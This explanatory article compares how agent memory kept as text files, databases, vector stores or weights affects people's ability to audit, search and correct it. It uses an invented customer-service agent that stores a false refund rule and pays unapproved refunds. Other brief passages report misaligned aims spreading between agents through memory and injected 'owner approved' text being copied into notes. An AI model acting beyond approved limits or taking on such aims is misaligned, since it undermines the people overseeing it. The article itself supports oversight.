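# How the format of an AI agent's memory affects whether people can inspect, search and correct it

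## What agent memory is and what it takes to inspect it

Agent memory is information that an AI agent stores in one session or context window and can use in a later one. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a search engine, a payment system or a code editor. A coding assistant may keep notes on the conventions of a repository, and a customer-service agent may carry the details of a case from one conversation to the next. Some developers store this information as sentences in plain files, and others store it as database entries that software finds by similarity of meaning. Some researchers store it as changes to the numbers inside the model. The format affects whether a person can read what the agent has stored, find everything it holds on one subject, or remove a mistake.

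### Why a model needs stored memory

A language model computes its output from its weights (the numbers set during training) and the text in its context window (the span of text it can process at one time). Everything about the current job must fit in that window, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the documents the agent has opened and the results of its tool calls. An agent's window fills quickly because the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Efficient Agents*). Once the window is full, the surrounding software must drop older text or replace it with a shorter item that carries the state forward, which is called compaction. *MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026) compares the window to a computer's limited RAM, a comparison that comes from an earlier system called MemGPT.

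According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), developers usually build agents as episodic systems that receive a task, act, and then reset when the session ends, losing whatever they learned. The next session starts from the same weights but without the previous session's text. A customer who explained a problem on Monday has to explain it again on Tuesday, unless a program saved Monday's text and puts it back into the context window.

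Larger windows help only in part. Ding and colleagues cite studies in which models overlooked information in the middle of a long prompt, or could effectively use much less text than their advertised window length. On a benchmark of 100 very long conversations, even models with million-token windows (a token is a word or a piece of one) did worse on long histories. Those tests date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may well do better. But a larger window does not prevent the reset between sessions.

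Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, give a compact notation for what a memory system does. Call everything stored at step t the memory state M_t. A formation step turns events into candidate memories, and an evolution step works them into the store, where it may merge duplicates, settle conflicts or discard entries. A retrieval step R then picks out the part that bears on the current task, and the agent chooses its action a_t with that part in view:

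m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)

a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q)

Here o_t is what the agent currently observes, Q is the task, m_t is whatever retrieval returned, and π is the agent's way of choosing an action. The second line contains m_t rather than the whole store M_t, so a note that retrieval never returns cannot affect the action. A person who reads the whole store may therefore read much that the agent did not have when it acted.

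### A false rule about refunds

In an invented example, a shop's policy lets its customer-service agent pay refunds under €50 without approval. After one session the agent wrongly notes: "Refunds under €500 need no approval." At the end of the week the system runs a consolidation, a background process in which a model merges, shortens or reorganises stored memories. The resulting summary contains the line "Paid refunds below €500 without approval, in line with policy." Some weeks later another pass adds an entry to a file of lessons: "Routine payments to customers do not need sign-off." This version omits the amount and extends the rule from refunds to payments in general. The summary and the lesson are derived memories, which a model writes from earlier messages or memories.

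Such a belief can enter the agent's memory without anyone lying to it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of the long-term stores of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged, 86–100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. OpenJarvis also kept the restriction on where a proposal applied in only 4–11% of the stored cases that had one. On this evidence, a supervisor's remark that the limit might go up to €500 for December could be stored as the unconditional rule in the note.

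Once in memory, a false note can change what the agent does for a long time. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen copies of a coding assistant on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The assistant's context reset every hour while its text files persisted, and its weights never changed, so anything it learned had to be in the files. One agent had falsely recorded that its command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably, and it was among the weakest tower builders in the group. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and compared the edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs. The edited agent scored significantly higher at building a tall tower. This is a single agent in a toy world, but the comparison is clean because the two copies differed only in the erased text. False notes do not always last. Another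 agent on the island had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, but it tried again from greater height and succeeded.

The refund rule can also survive through error reproduction, a term from *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). The agent acts on a stored rule, the record of what it did goes into memory, and a model that later draws lessons from the record infers the rule again. If someone deletes the €500 note, the store still holds logs of €300 refunds that went out without approval and that nobody objected to. A model looking for patterns in those logs could easily write the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* found associations between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this mechanism, but did not show that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

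Unwanted aims can also pass between agents through memory. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to induce such an aim in one agent. A later agent that did not start with the aim picked it up through memory and acted on it in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the aim outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only values.

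### Text, vectors and weights

Hu and colleagues sort agent memory into three forms by where the information is stored. Token-level memory consists of discrete units outside the model, mostly text but sometimes images or audio frames, that people and programs can inspect and revise one at a time. Parametric memory is stored in a model's parameters, either the original weights or small add-on modules that developers train alongside them. Latent memory is stored in the internal states that a model computes as it reads, such as its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Some systems save these states and load them later.

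Piskala illustrates the difference with one user's preference for technical answers. As token-level memory, the preference is a line of text about code examples, which the user can read and correct. As parametric memory, it is an add-on module that leads the model to give technical answers to people with her profile. As latent memory, it is a state that typically disappears when the session ends.

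Researchers disagree about where parametric memory ends and latent memory begins. Hu and colleagues class the research systems Titans and MemoryLLM as latent, while Yang and colleagues class both as parametric. Either label is defensible for Titans, because it updates the weights of a small network while the model is running. The difference matters little to someone trying to read the memory, because both forms are arrays of numbers that the model computes with. The term "learned memory" covers both.

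Vector stores are where the terminology misleads most. A vector store is a database that finds entries by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of texts. It may look like a neighbour of learned memory, but both Hu and colleagues and Piskala put it under token-level memory, in the same group as plain text chunks. (The "latent embeddings" that Hu and colleagues mention under latent memory are internal states of the model, which is another thing.) The refund rule might look like this in each format, with invented numbers:

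```
Plain text:    Refunds under €500 need no approval.
Vector store:  [3, 4] | "Refunds under €500 need no approval." | session 118
Weight change: layer 20, entry (311, 87): 0.0412 → 0.0419, and many more like it
```

A new employee could check the first line against the shop's policy. The second line contains the same sentence, plus two numbers and a session label. The third line can't be read on its own because the fact is spread over many small changes to weights that the model also uses for everything else it does.

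### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, turns a text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With two, one can draw each text as an arrow on paper, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

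cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the arrows, so only their directions affect the result. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, with 0 for a right angle.

In this example, the refund note has the embedding a = (3, 4). The agent's later question, "Can I pay this customer back without asking a manager?", has b = (4, 3), and a third text, "The customer prefers email", has c = (4, −3). All three vectors have length √(9 + 16) = 5.

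cos(a, b) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

cos(b, c) = (4 × 4 + 3 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 7 / 25 = 0.28

The store therefore returns the refund note and not the line about email, even though the question and the note share almost no words. Large stores use special indexes to avoid comparing the question with every entry.

Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, not whether they are true. A sentence with the correct limit of €50 differs from the false one by a single character and would probably get almost the same embedding, so a question about refunds would retrieve either or both.

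### The memory of record and the index

Most vector stores keep the source text beside the embedding because the language model takes text as input, and the embedding is only used to find that text. The question of "text versus embeddings" is therefore often about which copy is the memory of record, meaning the copy that the system treats as authoritative and can use to rebuild the others. The other copies are indexes, summaries or exports.

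Two shops could store the refund note in the same database and still differ in which copy is the record. In one shop, the agent's notes are text files, and a program computes embeddings from them so that the agent can search them. If the index is lost, the program can rebuild it from the files. In the other shop, the database row is the record, and the text file that a manager can download is only an export. If the manager changes €500 to €50 in that file, the agent will still read €500 because the database row hasn't changed.

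Copies can also become inconsistent. If someone deletes the note from the index but leaves it in the file, the next rebuild brings it back. If someone edits the text and no program recomputes the embedding, searches will still match the new sentence by the old one's meaning. Ding and colleagues describe how a deletion in a vector store commonly changes the index but leaves the deleted text's influence in summaries and cached prompts. Readable text may also be derived from another record. Some of the systems they survey compute the agent's current state from an append-only log, where new entries are added and old ones never change, so a correction to the current state alone would be lost when the log is replayed.

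### Auditing, searching and correcting

Legibility is how well a person can tell what a memory holds, find a given item in it, and change that item. A format may make one of these tasks easy and another hard.

An auditor looks for anything wrong or dangerous in an agent's memory without knowing beforehand what that will be, and so needs access to all of it in a form a person can read. Provenance, the record of which source, session and author an entry came from, matters nearly as much. For example, "Refunds under €500 need no approval" looks like any other policy until the auditor learns that it came from a remark nobody confirmed. The auditor also needs a log of what the agent retrieved at the time to explain a particular refund, because the agent acts on what it retrieves.

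People search a memory when they already know the subject. The shop's manager hears of an unapproved €300 refund and wants every entry that bears on approvals. An agent can do its work with a few relevant entries, but the manager needs all of them, including any with unexpected wording. A keyword search for "refund" finds the note and the weekly summary but misses the lesson about routine payments, which is the broadest of the three and doesn't contain "refund", "€500" or "approval".

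To correct the memory, the manager has to change this belief without changing the others, and see the agent's behaviour change as a result. This requires a format in which one item can be changed by itself, and a way to trace what a model derived from that item. If the memory is kept as text or in a vector store, the manager has three entries to deal with. If it is kept in the model's weights, there may be no separate entries, and Ding and colleagues note that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they would delete a row from a table.

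The surveys favour readable formats on all of these points. Yang and colleagues call textual memory easier to "inspect, edit, retrieve, and cite", and Hu and colleagues recommend token-level memory for legal and other high-stakes work where people must be able to verify where information came from. These judgements are about what the formats allow in principle, and experiments are needed to show how well people manage in practice. Most research has been on other problems. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for what they call a scoped map of the field, not a census, and found that 269 deal with retrieval, 88 with auditing and 66 with forgetting. Only 27 offer any mechanism for rollback, which the manager would need for the refunds the agent has already paid.

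## The case for plain-text files

Some developers make text files the memory of record because a person and an agent can work on the same file with the same tools. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, calls files "simple, universal primitives" for both. In the shop from the earlier example, the manager can open the agent's notes on refunds and read them without special software. If the refund limit is wrong, she changes €500 to €50 in any text editor, and the agent reads the new figure the next time it opens the file.

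There is some evidence that editing an agent's memory files can change one behaviour without affecting others. Almost all of the island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces extra building blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's two memory files. The average number of five-block towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, the most that the twelve starting blocks allow. Its scores on three other tasks did not change.

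Files may also suit the agent. Paterson, in *Agent memory as a file format*, argues that a memory system with its own interface limits an agent to the operations the designer foresaw, whereas an agent with a folder of files can use all its command-line skills. Paterson has seen agents run find-and-replace scripts across an entire collection of notes, and put small tables inside notes and query them as a database. On this view, the advantage grows as models improve, because they write and search their notes better without any change to the format. Paterson bases these claims on personal experience, not measurement.

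Files are also easy to move. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, this open-source personal agent can import the memory of three other agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Hermes) by copying their Markdown files into its own workspace. Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Memory stored in a model's weights couldn't move this way, because a change to one model's weights fits only that model.

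### From MemGPT's memory block to Letta's files

Letta's present design grew out of MemGPT, a program for coping with small context windows (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). MemGPT borrowed the idea of virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between RAM and disk so that programs seem to have more RAM than the computer contains. Every MemGPT prompt includes a fixed-size block of free text, called the working context, which holds key facts about the user and the character the agent plays. The agent edits this block through function calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding program carries out. Because the whole block goes into every prompt, a person who reads it can be sure that the model received that text.

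The prompt also contains a queue of recent messages. When the prompt fills, say, 70% of the context window, the program warns the model, which can then save anything important to the working context or to a larger store. When the window is full, the program removes perhaps half of the messages and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The original messages stay in a searchable database called recall storage, so people can still check the summary against them for errors.

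Packer and colleagues tested whether access to those originals helps a model answer questions about earlier conversations, using a language model to judge the answers. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% of the questions correctly when it had only a summary of the five past conversations, and 93.4% when it could search the full history with MemGPT. The result supports keeping source text, but it does not show whether files work better than databases, because MemGPT kept its messages in a database.

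MemGPT also relied partly on embeddings to find text. Its third store, archival storage, held text of any length for long-term knowledge. In the document search experiments, this store ran on PostgreSQL, a standard database, with an extension for embeddings, and returned passages by cosine similarity. The design therefore combined a small readable block with a vector store.

Packer and Wooders later founded Letta. Its earlier agents kept their memory in named blocks of text, which they edited through memory tools on a server. Letta has since replaced the blocks with MemFS, a folder of Markdown files. For reasons similar to Paterson's, the company found that memory tools restricted what an agent could do, while an agent with files can search its memory, loop over it and rewrite it with a script.

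Letta's *MemFS* describes the layout. Each file other than an index begins with a short header that gives its name and a description of its contents. The shop's agent might have this folder:

```
MEMORY.md              index: lists the directories below
persona.md             in the prompt on every turn
refund-policy.md       in the prompt on every turn
reference/
    MEMORY.md          index: lists the files in this directory
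    supplier-terms.md  read only when the agent opens it
```

Files at the root go into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context window) on every turn. Directories with their own index stay out of the prompt, but the root index points to them, and the agent follows directory and file names to find what it needs. An older edition of Letta's *MemFS* instead describes a directory called `system/` that holds the files that always load, while the agent sees only the names and descriptions of the rest. In both versions, a file's location determines whether the agent always has it, so the manager can see from the path alone that the refund policy is in every prompt and the supplier terms are not.

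MemFS has no vector index by default, and agents find notes with ordinary file search. Developers who want search by meaning can install an add-on that relies on QMD, a local search engine. Stanford CS145's *Giving AI Agents a Long Memory* explains that QMD combines keywords, embeddings and a language model that reorders the results.

MemFS keeps an agent's memory in a repository in git, the version-control system that programmers use for code, and the files on a given computer are a working copy. When a manager corrects a file in a text editor and saves it, only that copy changes. If the agent is hosted in Letta's cloud, the correction becomes part of its memory everywhere only after someone commits it and pushes it to the repository.

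### Claude Code's notes and Anthropic's memory stores

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, people write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude saves its own notes in a separate folder called auto memory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. It saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing project work, and pointers to outside information. It leaves out anything it can work out from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers.

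This separation matters for auditing. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that an agent's guess can take on the same authority as an approved rule when both are stored in the same place. If the shop kept its policy in the file that people write, and "Refunds under €500 need no approval" appeared in the agent's folder, the manager would know from the location that no colleague had meant to set that limit.

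Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file in full at the start of a session, but skips the file if it is larger than 4 MiB. The auto-memory folder has a topic file for each memory and an index called MEMORY.md, with one line per memory. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. An index whose lines average more than about 125 characters reaches the size limit before the line limit. Claude opens the topic files only when it needs them.

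People can open the stored files with `/memory` and list the ones loaded into the current session with `/context`. They need the second command because the text on disk can differ from the text in the prompt. For example, Claude Code strips out certain comments that people leave for one another in CLAUDE.md. If a manager wrote a correction inside such a comment, she would see it whenever she opened the file, but Claude Code would not load it for the model.

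Anthropic also offers memory stores to developers whose agents run on its platform. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary directory. The agent reads and writes the documents with its usual file tools, and people can read and edit them through a web console or from their own programs. The documents need not exist as files on anyone's computer, but as with ordinary files, people and the agent can work on the same text in the same way.

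A developer can attach up to eight stores to one session and make any of them read-only. The shop could put its approved refund limits in a read-only store and let the agent keep its own notes in another. The agent could still write a note that contradicts the limits, but it could not overwrite them. The agent's reads and writes also appear in the session's event log as ordinary tool calls, so an auditor trying to explain a €300 refund could check whether the agent opened the document containing the limits before it paid.

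### OpenClaw's daily notes and long-term file

OpenClaw makes the strongest claim for plain text. Its overview says that the model remembers only what it saves to disk and that "there is no hidden state". OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* adds that people can inspect and edit every memory surface with a text editor.

The main files differ in how long their contents are supposed to matter. USER.md holds the user's preferences, which the agent writes as instructions, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. Both load at the start of a session. The agent writes its running observations to a dated note for each day. Only today's and yesterday's notes load automatically, when the user starts a new session or resets the old one, and the agent has to search for older ones. Just before compaction, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to the daily note.

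OpenClaw then runs a scheduled consolidation, called dreaming, which moves selected material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. A program scores the candidates, partly by how often the agent has recalled them, and a model then selects which entries to merge or replace. Another file, DREAMS.md, contains a summary of the changes for people to read.

OpenClaw defends this division of labour on the grounds that search over note files does about as well as much heavier designs, and that careless decisions about what to write do more damage than the choice of index. If that is right, it favours readable formats, because a person can review what an agent wrote but can do little about how an index ranks it.

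But the slogan about hidden state is not quite accurate, because OpenClaw keeps some of its memory in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file. This database holds the short-term scores from dreaming. It also holds standing intents, which are instructions that wait for an event, such as an instruction to mention the changelog when a release comes up. If the shop's agent had a standing intent to offer a refund whenever a customer complained of a late delivery, a manager who read all the Markdown files would not find it.

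OpenClaw is committed to text files, but it also keeps provenance in the database because plain text is poor evidence of where an entry came from. A web page or a customer's message can contain the words "the owner approved this", and an agent may copy them into a note. OpenClaw's code therefore records the origin of each entry in a column that the model can't change by writing prose.

### A vector index as a disposable copy

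A system that uses files as the record can still support search by meaning. Paterson's format, the memoryfield, is a folder or zip archive of Markdown pages with an optional SQLite file of embeddings. Paterson calls this file, the index, "a deletable cache, not the system", since a program can rebuild it from the pages. OpenClaw likewise has one command that clears its index's derived data without touching the files and another that rebuilds it.

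Paterson wants pages of continuous prose, because a fact taken out of context means little to the agent or to a person. For example, a page could record that a supervisor said the refund limit might go up to €500 for December, whereas a list of extracted facts could easily keep the number but lose the doubt and the date. Each page must fit in one embedding, which sets a soft limit of about 8 KB, or roughly 1,300 words.

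Paterson disagrees with designs that rely on links to help an agent find a page. A page N links away from the front page takes N + 1 tool calls to reach, at perhaps two or three seconds each, so a page four links deep takes five calls and 10 to 15 seconds. A memoryfield needs at most two calls, one to search and one to read all the matching pages together. Accuracy is a bigger worry than speed, because an agent that follows links must judge a page by its title or link text and so misses useful remarks in pages about something else. Paterson criticises linked wikis, but the objection also applies to Letta's signposts. If a note about supplier payments contained the lesson that routine payments need no sign-off, its file name would give the agent no reason to open it during a refund. Letta's optional search add-on partly addresses this problem.

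### Stale notes and unread lines

Advocates of files concede that notes pile up. According to AAIF, a memory file collects current guidance, old decisions, duplicates and guesses, so its contents become harder to trust even though the format stays transparent. The island agents' files, for example, grew at a roughly steady rate over the thirty hours, and Cloos and colleagues found that the agents rarely deleted anything. Letta considers some loss of order inevitable over long use. Anthropic warns that when two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. A shop whose files contained both the €50 policy and the €500 note could therefore get different decisions on different days.

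Paterson replies that clutter does no harm because a search by meaning never returns irrelevant notes. But such a search can still return notes that are relevant but false, such as the refund rule. The advice to put sources in each note is more useful here, because a later reader can check the note against them.

Other developers rely on regular tidying. Letta's defragmentation routine backs up the memory, then has a second agent split large files, merge duplicates and arrange the result as 15 to 25 files. Anthropic lets developers run a consolidation that writes to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Keeping the earlier text is sensible because the model that does the tidying can introduce errors, as it did with the refund rule, and a person can then at least compare the two versions. AAIF's own remedy is to keep approved instructions, lasting facts and temporary notes in separate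 places. This seems the soundest of the responses because it limits what a bad note can be mistaken for, even before anyone has found it.

The advocates also concede that an agent may never read what is on disk. If the manager adds the correct limit at the bottom of a Claude Code index that already has 230 lines, the next session won't see it, because only the first 200 lines are loaded. OpenClaw likewise leaves an oversized MEMORY.md whole on disk but shortens the copy that goes into the prompt. It also leaves a file out of the prompt entirely if OpenClaw's records mark the contents as untrusted. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where an agent has no indication that a fact it needs exists in long-term storage.

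Loading everything would solve this for a small memory, but Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because longer files take up more of the context window and Claude follows them less reliably. So developers keep the limits and try to make them visible. When Claude writes an index that exceeds the limit, Claude Code saves the file but returns an error with an instruction to shorten it. OpenClaw has a command that shows each file's size on disk beside the size of its copy in the prompt. The manager who corrected line 231 would need to run a check like this, because the file itself would look right to her.

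## The case for databases and vector search

The manager's correction on line 231 went unread because Claude Code loads its index from the top, whatever the agent is working on. In a database, the correction would be a separate entry with fields for its source, date, scope and status, and software would fetch it for any query about refunds. Only the matching entries go into the prompt, so the store can grow without filling the context window. Mem0 and Zep have published detailed arguments against files, but both companies have a commercial interest because they sell memory systems of this kind.

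### Why files may not scale

According to Mem0's *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File?* (2026), files work for about 200 stable memories with one user and one agent. Loading 500 memories takes about 15,000 tokens and loading 10,000 memories takes over 300,000, whereas Mem0 retrieves about 2,000 tokens whatever the size of the store. The figures for files assume that the agent loads everything, which Letta and Claude Code avoid by loading an index and opening other files when needed. Zep's *Markdown is not agent memory* argues more convincingly against those designs that choosing a file from a list of descriptions is already a form of retrieval, and that a model does it less well as the list grows.

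Mem0's earlier tests support the point about token use and speed, but not the one about accuracy. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions about ten long conversations and had another model judge the answers. The model got 73% right with the whole conversation, about 26,000 tokens, in its prompt. With Mem0, it got 67% right using about 1,800 tokens, and 95% of responses took no more than about 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the whole conversation.

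Another argument for databases is search by meaning, which may find the lesson about routine payments when a keyword search misses it. Files can have an embedding index too, as OpenClaw's do, but Mem0 objects that developers must then keep the index in sync with the files.

Files also cause problems when several agents write at once. Suppose two customers contact the shop at the same moment, and two copies of the agent open the same notes. Each adds a line and saves the whole file, so the second save erases the first copy's line. Database transactions stop one write from silently overwriting another. Git can too, but Zep points out that edits to two related files may merge cleanly and still contradict each other. One file could record that the shop paid a refund while another lists the same refund as awaiting approval.

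Zep's strongest argument is that a Markdown file keeps too little history. A line in the file shows what the agent wrote, but not what the line replaced, what it came from or when it was true. Git adds who changed the line and when, but it would not show that the €500 limit came from a remark about December. Zep argues that every fact should have a link to its source and the dates between which it was true, so that an auditor could look up the refund limit on 3 December. An agent could write the same details into a file, but a database can reject an entry that lacks them.

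Zep also calls the benefit of human review "mostly theoretical", because agents write their own files and people rarely audit them, but it gives no data for this. If that's true, it weakens the case for files but does little to support databases, since people who ignore a folder of notes are unlikely to read thousands of database rows. A database does make automatic checks easier, such as a rule that no entry about refund limits takes effect without a manager's name in the approval field. Mem0 concedes that files are easier to read and debug than a vector database.

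### How Mem0 writes an entry

Chhikara and colleagues describe Mem0's original method. After each exchange, a model received the two newest messages, a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them, and extracted candidate facts. For each candidate, the database returned the ten existing entries with the most similar embeddings. The model then compared the candidate with those entries and chose one of four operations:

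| Operation | When the model should choose it |
|---|---|
| ADD | No existing entry has the same meaning |
| UPDATE | The candidate adds detail to an existing entry |
| DELETE | The candidate contradicts an existing entry |
| NOOP | The store needs no change |

If the model turned the supervisor's remark about December into the candidate fact "Refunds under €500 need no approval," the search would return the correct €50 rule, because the two sentences have almost the same embedding. The model might then treat the two as contradictory and delete the correct one.

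Mem0 no longer works this way. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwrites sometimes erased key information and that deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. Since April 2026, a single model call has extracted facts and added them without changing or deleting existing entries. Mem0's *Add Memory* confirms this for both the hosted and open-source versions, and zby's *Mem0*, an independent reading of the open-source code, found the same in May 2026. This add-only rule covers only automatic extraction. Applications can still update or delete entries explicitly, and one of Mem0's plugins has a consolidation routine that merges duplicates, drops stale entries and rewrites vague ones.

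To save a memory, Mem0 now first looks up related entries so that it can avoid storing the same fact twice. A model then extracts the new facts, and software removes duplicates and computes an embedding for each remaining fact. Mem0 stores the text and its fields in an SQL database (SQL is the standard language for querying tables) and the embeddings in a vector database. It calls the SQL database the "source of truth", so the authoritative copy of each memory is readable text.

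With this method the shop would have both refund limits in its store, and the ranking would have to put the right one first. Mem0 ranks by relevance and recency, but the false limit is newer, so recency would raise its rank. Mem0's own results suggest that contradictions remain difficult. On BEAM, a benchmark with very long histories, it scored 64.1 overall at one million tokens but only 35.7 on resolving contradictions.

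Mem0 now also gives facts from the agent's own messages the same weight as facts from users, which helps the agent remember what it has done. Mem0 reports that its score for recalling an assistant's statements rose from 46.4 to 98.2 on LongMemEval, another memory benchmark. However, the shop's agent could store "I refunded €300 without approval" with the same weight as the supervisor's instructions, and a model could later infer the false rule from it again.

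### How a query finds an entry

When the agent asks whether it may pay a refund, the store returns the entries closest to the question in meaning, up to a fixed number such as five or ten. The application then puts some or all of them in the prompt. Comparing the question with every entry guarantees finding the closest ones, but search time grows in proportion to the number of entries.

Large stores therefore use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which compares the question with only some of the entries. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) describes a well-known design called HNSW, a graph with several layers. The bottom layer contains every entry, linked to others that are close to it in meaning. Each higher layer contains fewer entries and so has longer links.

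A search takes large steps at first and smaller ones later. It begins at a fixed entry in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked entry closest to the question. When no linked entry is closer than the current one, it drops to the next layer and continues from the same entry. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best entries found so far, and stops when the nearest unexplored candidate is further from the question than the worst entry on the list.

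The index picks each entry's highest layer at random:

l = ⌊−ln(u) · m⌋

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, m is a setting, and the brackets mean rounding down. The chance that an entry reaches layer l or higher is e^(−l/m). If m is 1/ln 10, or about 0.43, one entry in ten reaches layer 1 and one in a hundred reaches layer 2. A store of 100,000 entries would have about 10,000 in layer 1 and 1,000 in layer 2, so a search can cross the store in a few long steps.

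In exchange for this speed, the search can miss some of the nearest entries. It can stop at an entry whose neighbours in the graph are all further from the question, even though a closer entry exists elsewhere. Recall is the share of the true k nearest entries that the search returns, so finding nine of the ten nearest gives a recall of 0.9.

Most products combine search by meaning with other signals. Mem0 scores entries by meaning, by keywords and by the people or things they mention. In the open-source version, the keyword and mention scores can reorder the entries that the search by meaning found, but can't add new ones.

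A database also allows searches that involve no embeddings. Stanford CS145 gives a sample table in which each observation has a session, project, date and kind as well as its text and embedding. The shop's manager could list every stored decision about refunds, newest first:

```
SELECT content, session_id, created_at
FROM observations
WHERE kind = 'decision' AND content LIKE '%refund%'
ORDER BY created_at DESC;
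```

A developer can also change how the agent's results are ranked by editing a query like this, without rebuilding the store.

### Cloudflare's typed memories

*Agents that remember* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, argues that a few fixed operations work better than direct access to files, because an agent with files spends tokens working out how to store and search its notes. Cloudflare's memory service, Agent Memory, is still in private beta, according to its documentation.

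A model extracts memories from the conversation, and a verifier runs eight checks on each one against the transcript, including whether the dates are right and whether the conversation supports any inference in the memory. The verifier then passes, corrects or drops the memory. A good verifier would notice that the supervisor's remark was tentative and applied only to December. But by default the same language model extracts and verifies the memories, so it might make the same mistake twice.

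The service sorts what remains into facts, events, instructions and tasks. Facts and instructions also get a topic key, and a new entry replaces an older one with the same key, though the old version stays in the history. If both refund limits had the key "refund approval limit", the false rule would replace the correct one, but the manager could still find the correct one in the history. She could also check the original conversation, because the service keeps all messages word for word, according to Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*.

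To read from memory, the service runs five searches at the same time. Two match words, one in the memories and the other in the raw messages. A third looks up an exact topic key. The last two look for embeddings close to that of the question and to that of a hypothetical answer written by a model. The service merges the results with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores entries by their position in each list. In its usual form, each list that contains an entry adds w / (60 + r) to the entry's score, where r is the entry's position in the list and w is the list's weight.

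Suppose the topic-key search has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1. The false refund rule comes first by topic key and second by embedding, while the lesson about routine payments comes first by embedding and third by words:

Refund rule: 2/61 + 1/62 ≈ 0.049

Payments lesson: 1/61 + 1/63 ≈ 0.032

The refund rule therefore ranks higher. Cloudflare gives topic keys the highest weight but does not publish the numbers, so a customer couldn't do this calculation for a real query.

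A final model then writes an answer from the top entries. In Cloudflare's sample code, the agent receives only that answer, which may contain a sentence that appears in no entry. An auditor who wants to know why the agent paid €300 would need a log of these answers as well as the stored memories. Under Cloudflare's sample instructions, the agent should not treat recalled memories as guaranteed truth, and should confirm important ones with the user before an irreversible action. For a refund, the agent would have to confirm with the manager, since the customer wants the money.

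InfoQ (2026) reports two criticisms from an outside evaluation by Kristopher Dunham. Extraction quality depends on models that developers don't control, so he advises them to store critical facts explicitly. And customers can export their facts but not the retrieval pipeline.

### An entry with a status field

Zep sells databases but is also critical of plain vector stores. An embedding search ranks a fact from six months ago as high as yesterday's if the text matches equally well, and it treats an unverified aside like a confirmed record. Li and Shi-Nash (2026), in *MRMS*, propose an entry that joins a readable claim and a vector to the fields that a vector store may lack. For the refund rule it might look like this:

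```
claim:       Refunds under €500 need no approval.
vector:      [3, 4]
source:      supervisor's remark, session 118, 2 December
scope:       customer refunds
confidence:  low
status:      provisional
revisions:   none
```

The structured record is authoritative, and software can rebuild the vector from it. Before searching by meaning, the system filters out entries that are outside the current scope or no longer active. A third component, a graph, records which entries support, contradict or replace others. A provisional entry needs more support before it can guide the agent. This requirement would keep the false rule from guiding the agent at first, but the agent's own unapproved refunds could later count as support for it.

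Li and Shi-Nash tested a prototype on 800 synthetic tasks with an average of 17 records each. In 100 of the tasks, a newer entry had replaced an older one, and the system had to select only the newer. Vector search alone succeeded in one of these, and adding filters for user, task and source did not help. When the system also used status and recency, it succeeded in all 100. But the test data already contained the right status for each entry, so the result shows that a status field works when it is correct. A model that misread the supervisor's remark could also assign the wrong status.

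### What a person can and cannot read

A person who opens one of these stores can read the text of each entry, its fields and, if the developer keeps them, the original messages. The vector is unreadable, since no one could tell from the numbers 3 and 4 that the entry describes a limit of €500. The manager may see that an entry scored 0.96 and ranked first, but not which words made it resemble the question. She also can't see why the model extracted one fact from a conversation and ignored another. An ignored fact leaves no entry, so she could discover the omission only by reading the conversation.

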